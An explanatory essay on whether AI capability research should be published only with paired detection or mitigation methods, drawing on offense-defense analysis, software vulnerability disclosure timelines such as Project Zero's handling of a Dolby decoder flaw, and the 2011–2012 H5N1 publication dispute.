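# Requiring AI Capability Papers to Publish Detection or Mitigation Methods

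## What the requirement would demand and how to judge it

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes makes a harm easier to commit. A paper may describe an attack on a widely used system, a company may release a program that produces convincing fakes, or a research group may show that a safeguard fails. A capability publication is any paper, code release, model or announcement that demonstrates or provides an ability people could misuse. Since about 2018, researchers have debated whether such work should appear only with a paired countermeasure, which is a defense against the same harm issued with the publication. The countermeasure may be a detection method, which is a way to tell that a harmful use is happening or that an item came from an AI system. It may also be a mitigation, which is a change that prevents or reduces a harm, such as a software patch.

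Suppose a university team builds a system that imitates a person's voice from a short recording. Translators and audio editors could use it, but so could a caller who rings a pensioner, sounds like her grandson and asks for money. Today the team can post its paper and code as soon as it finishes. Under the requirement, it would have to publish a defense at the same time, such as a detector that phone companies could run on incoming calls or a hidden watermark in every recording the system produces. The team could not publish the paper until it had a defense.

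The best defense may be outside the research team's control. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) noted that a caller in the United States could easily fake a number so that the call seemed to come from a family member. Phone companies can make that harder, but researchers publishing a voice-cloning paper cannot.

### Four choices on which proposals differ

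Proposals of this kind all require capability papers to be paired with a detection or mitigation method. They differ on what triggers the requirement, what counts as such a method, when it must exist, and who judges it.

The requirement could take effect with the release of a paper, code, trained weights (the numbers that make a model work) or a finished product. Each of these serves different people. People with almost no skill can use a finished product, while a paper helps only readers who can rebuild the method from a description. A requirement that started with the product would hinder casual fraudsters but do little about a capable criminal group. Starting with the paper would address both, but it would also burden much ordinary research. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) includes preprints, blog posts and open-source code in its definition of "publication"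 because some AI research bypasses peer review entirely.

Any threshold for deciding which papers the requirement covers will miss some dangerous work. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two harmless results combine into something harmful, and a "slow drip problem", in which a field advances in steps too small for any single paper to stand out. A rule applied to one paper at a time is poorly suited to catching either.

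How many papers would comply depends largely on how strictly the requirement defines a countermeasure. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated with papers from 2026) audited 54 papers that present autonomous hacking agents built on large language models. It credited a paper with a concrete countermeasure if its authors had reported a flaw or a bypassed safeguard to those responsible for it, restricted access to their tool for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to this kind of attacker. Eight papers qualified, although 31 had acknowledged the possibility of misuse. Counting generic advice as well, such as hardening one's systems, raised the number to 17. Withholding complicates the judgment further, because among the papers that withheld both code and prompts, doing so was the only concrete countermeasure.

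Softer versions do not require authors to build anything. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for research on language technology, suggests in its checklist that authors consider citing earlier work on ways to reduce the risk, such as "providing defenses in addition to attacks." Partnership on AI wants authors to "signpost mitigations" where appropriate, such as algorithms that detect manipulated images. At the strict end, one legislative proposal would require every organization that develops a general-purpose generative model for public use to demonstrate a reliable detector and make it publicly available before releasing the model.

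A strict rule also needs a standard of proof. A detector that recognizes last year's fakes may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) also describes the opposing view that defenses built before researchers understand a threat can be premature, weak or misleading. A publication deadline would give authors a reason to produce such defenses.

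The best-known model for timing publication comes from software. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after a fix or a deadline, often ninety days. During this agreed period, called an embargo, only those preparing the defense know of the finding. Ovadya and Whittlestone add several arrangements for AI. A team can reassess the risk every two months and publish when defenses have caught up, or it can wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique. Staged release means publishing a model or result in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse. Structured access lets approved people use a capability under conditions without giving them the underlying model, data or method, and it can last as long as the danger does.

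None of these arrangements specifies whether the countermeasure only has to exist on the day of publication or must already be adopted, meaning that the people and systems that need it are using it. A voice detector on a code-sharing website protects nobody until a bank or phone company installs it, and a team of academics has little power to make that happen.

Authors can judge their own countermeasures with the least effort, but they also have the most to gain from a favorable verdict. Partnership on AI recommends that conferences review papers by risk in a separate process. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggests panels of outside experts, a network of peers to evaluate models, and publication requirements that increase with the risk reviewers see. It also suggests keeping a record of the papers reviewers reject as too risky, so that outsiders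 can check their decisions.

Outside judgment also makes it harder for laboratories to use safety as an excuse for secrecy. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warn that laboratories could cite the risk of misuse to justify keeping advances to themselves. A company that decided alone whether a countermeasure was good enough could hold back a commercially valuable result indefinitely and claim to be acting cautiously.

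### From risk assessment to the 2019 debate

Biology and computer security had procedures for hazardous findings well before AI did. In February 2017 a group of researchers met in Oxford to discuss how bad actors might use AI, and in 2018 some of them suggested assessing risks before publication. A team would analyze what could happen if a capability became widely available, then decide whether and how much to publish. The group modeled this on computer security, where researchers often publish a proof of concept instead of a fully working attack. They also imagined institutions that would hold back a result until safety measures were ready, while still crediting the researchers with being first. This is close to a pairing requirement, but the group raised it as a subject for research and stressed how much the field gained from openness.

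The Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, from the same year, included principles on both sides of the dispute. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that one favors restricting access when misuse is likely to endanger public health or safety, while another holds that AI research should remain open to all.

The question became practical in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Researchers at the University of Washington later defended releasing Grover, a fake news generator, because they thought it would help defenders. Many prominent researchers sharply criticized OpenAI, and Whittlestone and Ovadya traced much of the quarrel to differing beliefs about facts. People disagreed on whether misuse was a greater danger than the concentration of power that secrecy might bring, whether much more capable systems were near, and whether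 delaying release works. Supporters of delay expected defenders to use the time, while sceptics expected another group to release the same thing anyway.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that both sides of this debate had borrowed their terms from computer security, where disclosure often favors defense. The two sides disagreed about whether the same is true in AI. To examine this question, Shevlane and Dafoe adapted the concept of offense-defense balance from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending. Applied to knowledge, it means whether a given piece of published knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

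Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse. It also leaves out the benefits of publishing for science, the economy and public oversight, so publishing may still be worthwhile even when it fails the test on security grounds.

**What attackers gain.** The first consideration is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers or defenders would have had the knowledge without the publication. Attackers may discover a method themselves and share it, so one capable group can supply many weaker ones. If most attackers would have the method anyway, publishing it adds little harm.

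Before attackers can apply something new from a publication, they have to find the research, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and a good deal of further knowledge.

Transferability, which is how easily defensive knowledge can be turned into attack knowledge or the reverse, matters for pairing because the countermeasure is published too. The design of a detector shows a forger what to avoid. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*. Journalists and civil society groups want tools that detect deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), but wide access can make the tools less effective by informing adversaries. Attack knowledge, meanwhile, sometimes has almost no defensive use. Shevlane and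 Dafoe give the example of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, whose blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker.

How much defenders gain from a publication also depends on what they would have known without it. A software vendor usually learns something new from a report of a hidden flaw, but probably nobody learns anything from a report that criminals might use a voice-cloning system to impersonate people, since that misuse is obvious.

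If a warning is new to its readers, its value depends on how many more people and organizations start work on a defense because of it. They can succeed only if a solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers consider whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or superficial, whether defenders can detect the attack and whether detection is enough to stop or deter it, and whether the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defense.

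The last consideration is how hard the solution is to spread. The owner of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor. A remedy that millions of people must each apply will spread more slowly, and one that requires new hardware or new social habits may hardly spread at all.

In 2003, a security researcher revealed that anyone with one ordinary key to a building with a master-key system could obtain the key that opens every door. He wrote that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed, short of giving up master keys. Building owners across the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from a field in which publishing a flaw is normal. A pairing rule that required only that a countermeasure exist would have let his paper through, even though hardly anyone was going to pay for the countermeasure.

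Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to patch than software, on average. AI systems can replace people in conversation, trade or correspondence, and the vulnerability is then often a habit that society relies on. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. This worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of identity, and it would be hard to teach them not to. Software might detect the fake, but running it could mean monitoring calls, paying for large amounts of computation and wrongly flagging ordinary conversations.

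They tentatively conclude that publication will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from the general features of the field and did not count cases in which publication led to harm or to a defense. They accept that many misuses will have some workable solution, whether technical, institutional or behavioral.

### Who gains most, and the excuse that others will publish

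Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Weaker attackers cannot use what they read, and stronger ones would have worked it out themselves.

Let *a* be the chance that an attacker can apply a method after publication, and *d* the chance that the same attacker would have discovered it alone. Anyone able to discover the method can presumably apply it, so publication raises the attacker's chance of being able to use it by *a* − *d*. With invented figures, a novice with *a* = 5% and *d* = 0 gains 5 percentage points, an intelligence agency with *a* = 100% and *d* = 90% gains 10, and a competent criminal group with *a* = 80% and *d* = 10% gains 70.

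Who gains most from a release depends on its form. A deep scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code is more useful to weaker groups, because a strong group could write its own from the paper, and weights are most useful to groups that cannot afford to train a model. A countermeasure therefore has to suit the release. For example, one that deters amateurs may be adequate for a packaged tool but worthless for a paper that only experts can use.

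Researchers often argue that they aren't responsible for the risks of publishing, since another group will soon publish the same result. The argument looks sound in terms of counterfactual possession, because the attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude it. Every group in a field can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, everything gets published, even though each group believed its own decision made no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

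This works only as far as a field can act together. Some organizations or regions may ignore an agreement and gain a competitive edge, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "defector problem." A researcher who knows that a rival outside any agreement is about to publish has a real forecast, not just an excuse, and the rule handles that situation badly. It is better suited to the norms of a conference or professional community, which govern many people at once.

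Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers could give a release a "defensive bias" by putting extra effort into defensive tools and advice on best practice, publishing those widely, and circulating more dangerous knowledge only among scientists. A pairing requirement would make it mandatory to develop and publish defenses. It would not by itself restrict the dangerous knowledge, so a team could comply by publishing a detector while also putting everything an attacker needs on the internet.

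### A break-even example

How good would a countermeasure have to be? The example below is illustrative, and its figures describe no real case.

Suppose 100 attackers could use a method if they had it. Even without publication, 30 of them would have it and 10% of targets would be protected. Let exposure be the number of attackers who have the method multiplied by the share of targets that are unprotected. Without publication, exposure is 30 × 0.9 = 27.

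After a paired publication, all 100 attackers have the method, and the countermeasure raises the protected share of targets to *p*. Exposure is then 100 × (1 − *p*), which is lower than the 27 expected without publication only if *p* is higher than 73%. A countermeasure that protected two-thirds of targets would be a considerable success by ordinary standards, but defenders would still be worse off than if nobody had published.

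If 80 attackers would have had the method anyway, exposure without publication is 80 × 0.9 = 72, and the threshold falls to 28%. Every ten such attackers lower the threshold by nine percentage points.

| Attackers who would have the method anyway (of 100) | Exposure without publication | Protected share that publication must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% (publication cannot reduce exposure) |
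| 30 | 27 | 73% |
| 50 | 45 | 55% |
| 80 | 72 | 28% |
| 100 | 90 | 10% |

The result can depend on whether a team counts attackers who would get the method from another group. If 50 of the 80 attackers would get it from a rival laboratory's paper, a team that counts them needs to protect 28% of targets. A team that follows Shevlane and Dafoe's rule counts only the other 30 and needs to protect 73%.

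The protected share depends on adoption and quality. If 90% of targets install a detector and it stops the attack at 80% of those, the protected share is 72%, just short of the higher threshold. Adaptive attacks would lower it further. More severe harm does not change the threshold, because it multiplies exposure equally on both sides, but it does make a mistake more serious.

The effect of publication also changes over time. On the day of publication, the new countermeasure protects only 10% of targets, so exposure jumps from 27 to 90. Suppose that protection then rises by ten points a month until it reaches 90%, and that exposure would have stayed at 27 without publication. Monthly exposure falls below 27 in the eighth month, but total exposure since publication stays higher than it would have been without publication until the twenty-second month. A rule that requires a countermeasure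 to exist on the day of publication does nothing to reduce the added exposure while protection is still spreading.

An embargo can keep exposure from rising above its original 27. If defenders receive the countermeasure privately and bring protection to 80% before anything is published, exposure falls to 30 × 0.2 = 6 during the embargo, then rises to 20 when the paper comes out. Defenders end up better off than at the start because the countermeasure spread, but publishing the attack reverses part of that gain. On security grounds alone, also publishing the attack would be justified only if the publicity pushed protection above 94%, or if defenders would not have acted on a private warning.

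## Software flaws: telling the vendor before the public

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products have used embargoes for more than two decades. How much an embargo protects people depends on how quickly the vendor, the company or project responsible for fixing the flaw, can patch their devices. Researchers found a flaw in Android phones in 2025, and Google's own phones received the patch more than six months after the private report.

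### One flaw, from report to patch

Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, found this one in an audio decoder that Dolby supplies to phone makers. Google's messaging app on Android transcribes incoming audio before the owner opens the message, so an attacker only had to send an audio message. Project Zero (2026) showed that an attacker could combine this flaw with a second one, in a component of Google's Pixel 9, to take control of the phone without any action by its owner.

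The team sent Dolby a private report on June 26, 2025, with a 90-day deadline. The team warned Dolby that the flaw was highly exploitable and sent updates as it built a working demonstration.

The vendor then acknowledges the report and checks that the flaw is real. If the vendor doesn't reply, the finder can turn to a coordinator, an organization that relays reports and negotiates a schedule. Anthropic, an AI company that reports flaws its models find, announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would aim to turn to a coordinator after 15 days without a reply instead of 30.

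Dolby had a fix ready within the deadline, but each phone maker had to build it into its own software before the fix could reach users' phones.

| Date | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 26, 2025 | 0 | Project Zero reports the flaw to Dolby |
| September 18 | 84 | The first fix goes out, to Google's ChromeOS laptops |
| October 8 | 104 | Google's Pixel team receives the fix from Dolby |
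| October 15 | 111 | Project Zero publishes the details |
| November 12 | 139 | Samsung becomes the first phone maker to patch |
| January 5, 2026 | 193 | Pixel phones receive the patch |

Anyone could therefore read about the flaw for 82 days before Pixel owners had a patch. Project Zero published the second flaw in September 2025, after 90 days, and Pixel owners received that patch in January as well. Fixing either flaw sooner would have broken the chain, but the companies had given both a low priority.

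The public advisory, which tells customers what is wrong and how urgent it is, probably added to the delay. Dolby wrote that the flaw might increase the risk to Pixel phones if an attacker combined it with other known flaws, and that the risk to other types of device was low. Project Zero objected that an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own. Android's security team rated the flaw "Moderate", while Samsung rated it "Critical". Android has since changed its scale so that similar flaws will be rated critical.

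Apple's users were better off throughout. Apple had built the decoder with an extra memory check before anyone knew of the flaw, and Project Zero has not managed to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone.

### How deadlines became the compromise

Researchers once disagreed about whether to set a deadline at all. Supporters of non-disclosure argued that publishing a flaw before a patch exists needlessly exposes users to attack, so the vendor should decide when to tell the public. Supporters of full disclosure wanted the details published immediately. They thought attackers might already have them and that publicity would force vendors to act.

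In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University adopted a compromise. It told readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list on software flaws, that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC 2000). Critics called the rule too slow. One quoted by GovTech said that "the bad guys don't need 45 days," though he also thought that CERT/CC could not have satisfied both camps.

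CERT/CC still defends the 45-day rule in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It argues against publishing sooner because a large organization already finds 45 days hard to meet, and because announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety. It also argues against silence, since people find and publish flaws anyway. Without a responsible route to publication, finders often feel that they have to go public to make the vendor act.

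Members of Project Zero had reported flaws without deadlines for over a decade, letting vendors choose the timing. According to Project Zero (2019, since updated), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying the same flaws that researchers reported, so users could be attacked while they waited for a fix.

Project Zero's most disputed claim was that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers almost no help. A typical report covers only one part of a longer attack, and turning it into something reliable takes skill and time. The team reasoned that anyone able to do that could usually have found a similar flaw alone. In terms of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, Project Zero believed that few of the attackers who could use a report actually needed one.

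### The rules in 2026

CERT/CC still normally waits 45 days before publishing a flaw. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It warns vendors before it publishes and posts their statements even when they dispute its assessment. Since September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has hosted the online platform for this kind of coordination, taking over from Carnegie Mellon (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

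From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and if it met the deadline, Project Zero kept the details private for 30 days after the patch so that users could update. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published on day 90, unless a patch was nearly ready, in which case it could allow up to 14 more days.

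Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a simpler rule on November 13, 2026. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, even if no patch exists or users haven't had time to install it. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The main exceptions are for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, details that others have already published, and vendors who ask for earlier publication.

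| Organization | When it publishes |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report |
| Project Zero | 90 days after the report; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others; full technical details 30 days after a patch |
| VulnCheck, a security company | 120 days, under VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of March 2026 |

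Vendors get much less time when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Google sets a seven-day limit for these flaws because each further day of secrecy means more compromised devices.

If Project Zero's planned 30-day rule had applied to the Dolby flaw, and the companies had worked no faster, the details would have come out 54 days before the first fix and 163 days before the Pixel patch. Silvanovich expects vendors to work faster, but the vendors she consulted worried about shortening the deadline too quickly. They said that attackers would learn of flaws that nobody had fixed, that vendors might put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from other people, and that vendors unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the period in stages. Fox (2026) of Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, argues in *Responsible disclosure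 in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI cannot replace a process built on human judgment and trust.

In July 2025, Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces that a flaw exists long before it publishes the details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the affected product, the report date and the deadline. Willis (2025) said the aim was to shorten the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in the products that contain the supplier's code. A phone maker that sees a decoder announced can ask its supplier for the patch. Willis accepted that the announcements might draw attention to unfixed flaws but denied that they would help attackers, since everyone already assumes complex software has flaws.

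This is a form of staged release that AI researchers could easily copy. A laboratory could announce that it had found a way to defeat a certain kind of detector and give a publication date, without describing the method. However, an attacker would learn more from this announcement than from Project Zero's if people had previously assumed that the detector was sound.

The international standard for vulnerability disclosure does not set the length of the embargo. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), or ISO/IEC 29147, sets out how a vendor should receive and acknowledge reports, communicate with the finder and publish advisories. A companion standard covers how the vendor investigates and fixes the flaw. A vendor's policy must say how to make contact, but a disclosure timeline is optional. ISO/IEC explains that no single, fixed process could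 suit every case. A revision, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, has been under way since October 2025. Its draft scope covers anyone who practices disclosure, while the current edition covers vendors.

The software security field has agreed on roles and procedures for disclosing flaws, but not on a deadline. A pairing rule for AI papers could use the same procedures, but its drafters would still have to decide how long authors must wait before publishing. Waiting periods in the software industry range from 30 to 120 days.

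### What the figures show about deadlines

Vendors appear to respond to deadlines, according to Project Zero's own records. By July 2025, vendors had fixed or were still working on the flaws in 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline, and Project Zero had published only 95 flaws without a patch. Since February 2015, when it introduced the grace period, vendors had fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% during the grace period. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

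These figures don't isolate the effect of the deadline. Project Zero had no comparison group of similar reports without a deadline, and vendors were improving their security for other reasons over the same years. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors gave its reports priority over others, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people had reported.

A flaw also counts as fixed when the vendor releases a patch. By that measure Dolby met its deadline, even though no Android phone had the patch for another eight weeks.

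By November 3, 2026, Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 57 flaws reported that year that vendors had dealt with. Vendors took 30 days or less on 19 of them, 31 to 60 days on 17, and longer on the other 21. Two-thirds of the 57 would have missed the deadline planned for 2028. These figures make vendors look faster than they are, because slow fixes for recent reports are not yet in the count.

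The trial was also meant to show how long a fix takes to reach a user's device, but Project Zero lists the date any device was first protected as unknown for 46 of the 57 flaws. Defenders can see when a vendor finishes a fix much more often than they can see when it starts to protect the public.

Some people doubt that Google should be setting disclosure deadlines. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) pointed out that Google gains when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. It is somewhat reassuring that five of the six reports on the list that were past their deadline in November 2026 concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, though this also shows that a company can miss a deadline its own researchers set.

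### Why a patch gives the flaw away

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them and work out what was wrong. This is easier with open-source software, because developers often publish the fix in the public code before users receive the update. An attacker who works quickly can then target everyone who has not yet installed it.

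Project Zero has long treated a public code patch as equivalent to disclosing the flaw. Attackers have a strong incentive to study patches, while few defenders have the time, so withholding details of the flaw after a patch mainly keeps them from defenders. Defenders can use those details to check that the fix works, decide how urgently to install it and look for signs of an attack.

A fix for the Chrome browser goes through several steps before it protects users. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), a fix typically took weeks to get from the public code to the version most people run. Google now puts serious fixes directly into that version, releases security updates every week and is testing two a week. Assessing a flaw, then writing, testing and releasing the fix, can take one or two days. Chrome then downloads the update automatically but cannot apply it until the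 user restarts the browser, and people put that off.

AI has made it much cheaper to turn a patch into an attack. *Aftershock* (2026) examined fixes to Linux, the open-source system at the core of Android. These fixes become public before phone makers pass them on. AI agents turned such fixes into working Android attacks for hundreds of dollars each, a job that used to require specialists and a lot of manual work. *Aftershock* advises phone makers to treat each public fix as a signal that attacks are about to begin.

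Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is released. Project Zero therefore dropped the 30 days of secrecy it used to allow for updating. If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, the extra secrecy gives users a false sense of safety.

SecPod's *Zero-Day Vulnerability Protection* (2026) cites a widely quoted estimate by the security company Mandiant that flaws are exploited an average of seven days before they are patched. That average includes flaws that attackers found for themselves, so it does not measure how fast they work from a patch. It also does not separate the effect of AI from other causes. The *Aftershock* result is narrower but more relevant, because the agents started from the fixes.

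Defenders take far longer, an average of 43 days for an organization to patch a flaw, according to HCLSoftware, which cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. If a working attack can exist on the day the patch is released, the average organization is exposed for about six weeks, even when the finder and the vendor did everything correctly.

Cheap exploitation also weakens Project Zero's old argument that publishing unfixed flaws is nearly harmless because turning a report into an attack takes skill. If an agent can do that work for a few hundred dollars, many more attackers can use reports of flaws they could not have found themselves.

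AI also creates pressure to shorten the embargo, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery and gives this as a reason for its shorter deadlines. In another sign of rediscovery, 15 people, including a member of Project Zero, reported the hole that remained after Microsoft released an incomplete fix for a Windows flaw. Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compared an AI system with an older automated tool on the same part of Chrome and estimated from experiments that both could find about 60% of the flaws.

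The best length for an embargo depends partly on how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own. If they have a fixed daily chance *q* of finding it, the chance that they find it during an embargo of *T* days is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*. With a made-up *q* of 0.1%, the risk is 9% over 90 days and 3% over 30, so a long embargo adds little risk and gives the vendor time. With a *q* of 2%, the risk is 84% over 90 days and 45% over 30, so a shorter embargo is much safer, though still risky, provided that the vendor can finish in time.

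### Testing the conditions on AI misuse

Publishing a software flaw together with its fix works when a known vendor can make a complete fix and updates deliver it automatically. The Dolby case met these conditions only partly, and the delays occurred where it didn't meet them. AI misuse that exploits human trust usually meets them much less.

A private report is useful only if it goes to someone who can fix the problem. Dolby, Samsung and Google each controlled part of the repair and could be held to a deadline. When a fraudster imitates a grandson's voice on the telephone, no one can fix the weakness, which is people's trust in a familiar voice. The company behind the voice-cloning tool can refuse suspicious customers, but it can't recall a model that others have already downloaded. Some AI flaws do have a vendor. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, for example, can fix a gap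 in the chatbot's safeguards for every user.

Once a device has a correct patch, knowing about the flaw no longer helps anyone attack it. Embargoes assume that most users will eventually have that patch, after which publishing the details does little harm. Even software vendors sometimes release incomplete fixes, as happened with Windows. A detector for cloned voices may never be a complete fix, because forgers can adapt to it. If they do, the attack stays useful for as long as people trust voices, and no deadline, whether 30 days or 120, makes it safe to publish.

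Automatic updates give Chrome's users most of their protection without requiring them to understand a flaw or know it exists. For a public warning about voice fraud to work, each person has to hear it, believe it and remember it during an upsetting call. Institutions can change faster than individuals. A bank that accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity can end the practice with one decision and protect all its customers from that fraud, much as a vendor does with a patch. Researchers with a new voice-cloning method could warn such banks privately and give them 90 days to change their procedures before publishing. That delay would do little for a pensioner who gets a call at home from someone imitating her grandson.

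## The H5N1 influenza papers: publication without a ready defense

In 2011, two teams of virologists submitted papers on how they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They had no defense to publish alongside their methods. A software vendor can often patch a flaw within weeks of learning about it, but nobody could remove the danger from this virus that quickly. The argument over what to print lasted into the following summer and led to a series of US rules on such research, which the government most recently rewrote in July 2026.

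### Two experiments and a request to leave out the details

H5N1 rarely infects people, and usually does so after contact with infected birds. By early 2012, about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. Scientists did not know whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately showed that it could. Their modified viruses spread between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread in people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

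Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, months before either paper appeared, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that he called the experiment "stupid" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." After the press coverage that followed, anyone interested in such a virus knew it could be made.

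The papers went to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors recognized the risk of misuse. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, then reviewed them. The board, which could not give journals orders, unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this advice to the authors and journals in December 2011. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that people involved called it the first such recommendation in the life sciences.

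Board members explained their reasoning in a January 2012 statement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare. They feared that the full methods would help a person, organization or government build a similar virus, and they considered the world "inadequately prepared" for one.

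The virologist Vincent Racaniello argued for full publication. He thought the best experiments often come from little-known scientists who bring a fresh view to a problem (quoted in Zimmer, 2011, *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*). Restricting the details to established flu laboratories would shut those scientists out.

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this type of experiment for 60 days while governments discussed what to do, but they did not resume for a year.

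### Why nobody could run the vetted access

The board's advice depended on having a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as laboratories watching for dangerous flu strains. The US government said it was working on one. Under this form of structured access, the public would have read one version of the papers and approved scientists another.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva in February 2012 to consider redacting the papers and sharing the omitted details only with selected recipients. They had to work out who would qualify, which organization would decide, how to send the details securely and whether recipients in many countries with different laws would keep them secret. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and that "the redaction option is not viable" for these two papers. They preferred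 full publication, after a public explanation of the research and a review of its safety.

Ken Berns, a member of the NSABB, later said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on."

Some participants in Geneva also doubted that redaction would keep the details secret. Both teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what the journals had removed. This argument is only partly convincing, because redaction could still have slowed the moderately skilled groups that Shevlane and Dafoe expect to gain most from publication. Such a group might be able to follow a complete protocol but not fill the gaps in a partial one.

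Restricting access could also weaken flu surveillance worldwide, a problem that rarely arises with software. Surveillance depends on countries sharing samples of the viruses circulating within their borders, and WHO's members had agreed in 2011 that countries sharing samples should also share in the benefits. If the United States withheld findings that those countries could use, they might become less willing to cooperate.

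### The second vote

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to read the new versions and question both men. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's (NSABB, 2012).

The majority and the minority disagreed about what Fouchier's paper would enable. The majority did not think the mutations it described produced a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so they saw no immediate route to misuse. The minority thought the virus appeared to have both properties. The majority still asked that the paper leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

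Neither group based its vote on a countermeasure. The majority expected the findings to help with surveillance and vaccine planning but accepted that more research was needed to confirm these benefits. A strict pairing requirement would have made the board ask whether a defense existed, and none did. The papers would then have remained unpublished indefinitely, or their authors would have presented the hope of better surveillance as a countermeasure.

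*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export license, because it treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules. He argued that the rules exempt basic scientific research, but he applied under protest and received the license in April. Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement, and a Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a license. The requirement gave the government a legal power to stop publication, which the NSABB never had, but it did not advance the development of a defense.

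### What defenders could do with the findings

The redacted papers would still have given the valuable warning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. The case for publishing the details was that they could help with surveillance and vaccines.

*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that both teams had set out to find genetic markers of spread between mammals. A laboratory could compare these markers with the genetic sequence of a virus from a sick bird or farm worker. If they matched, health officials would know to investigate that outbreak first. The list of mutations would therefore work as a detection method, but nobody could publish it without also revealing much of what an attacker would want to know.

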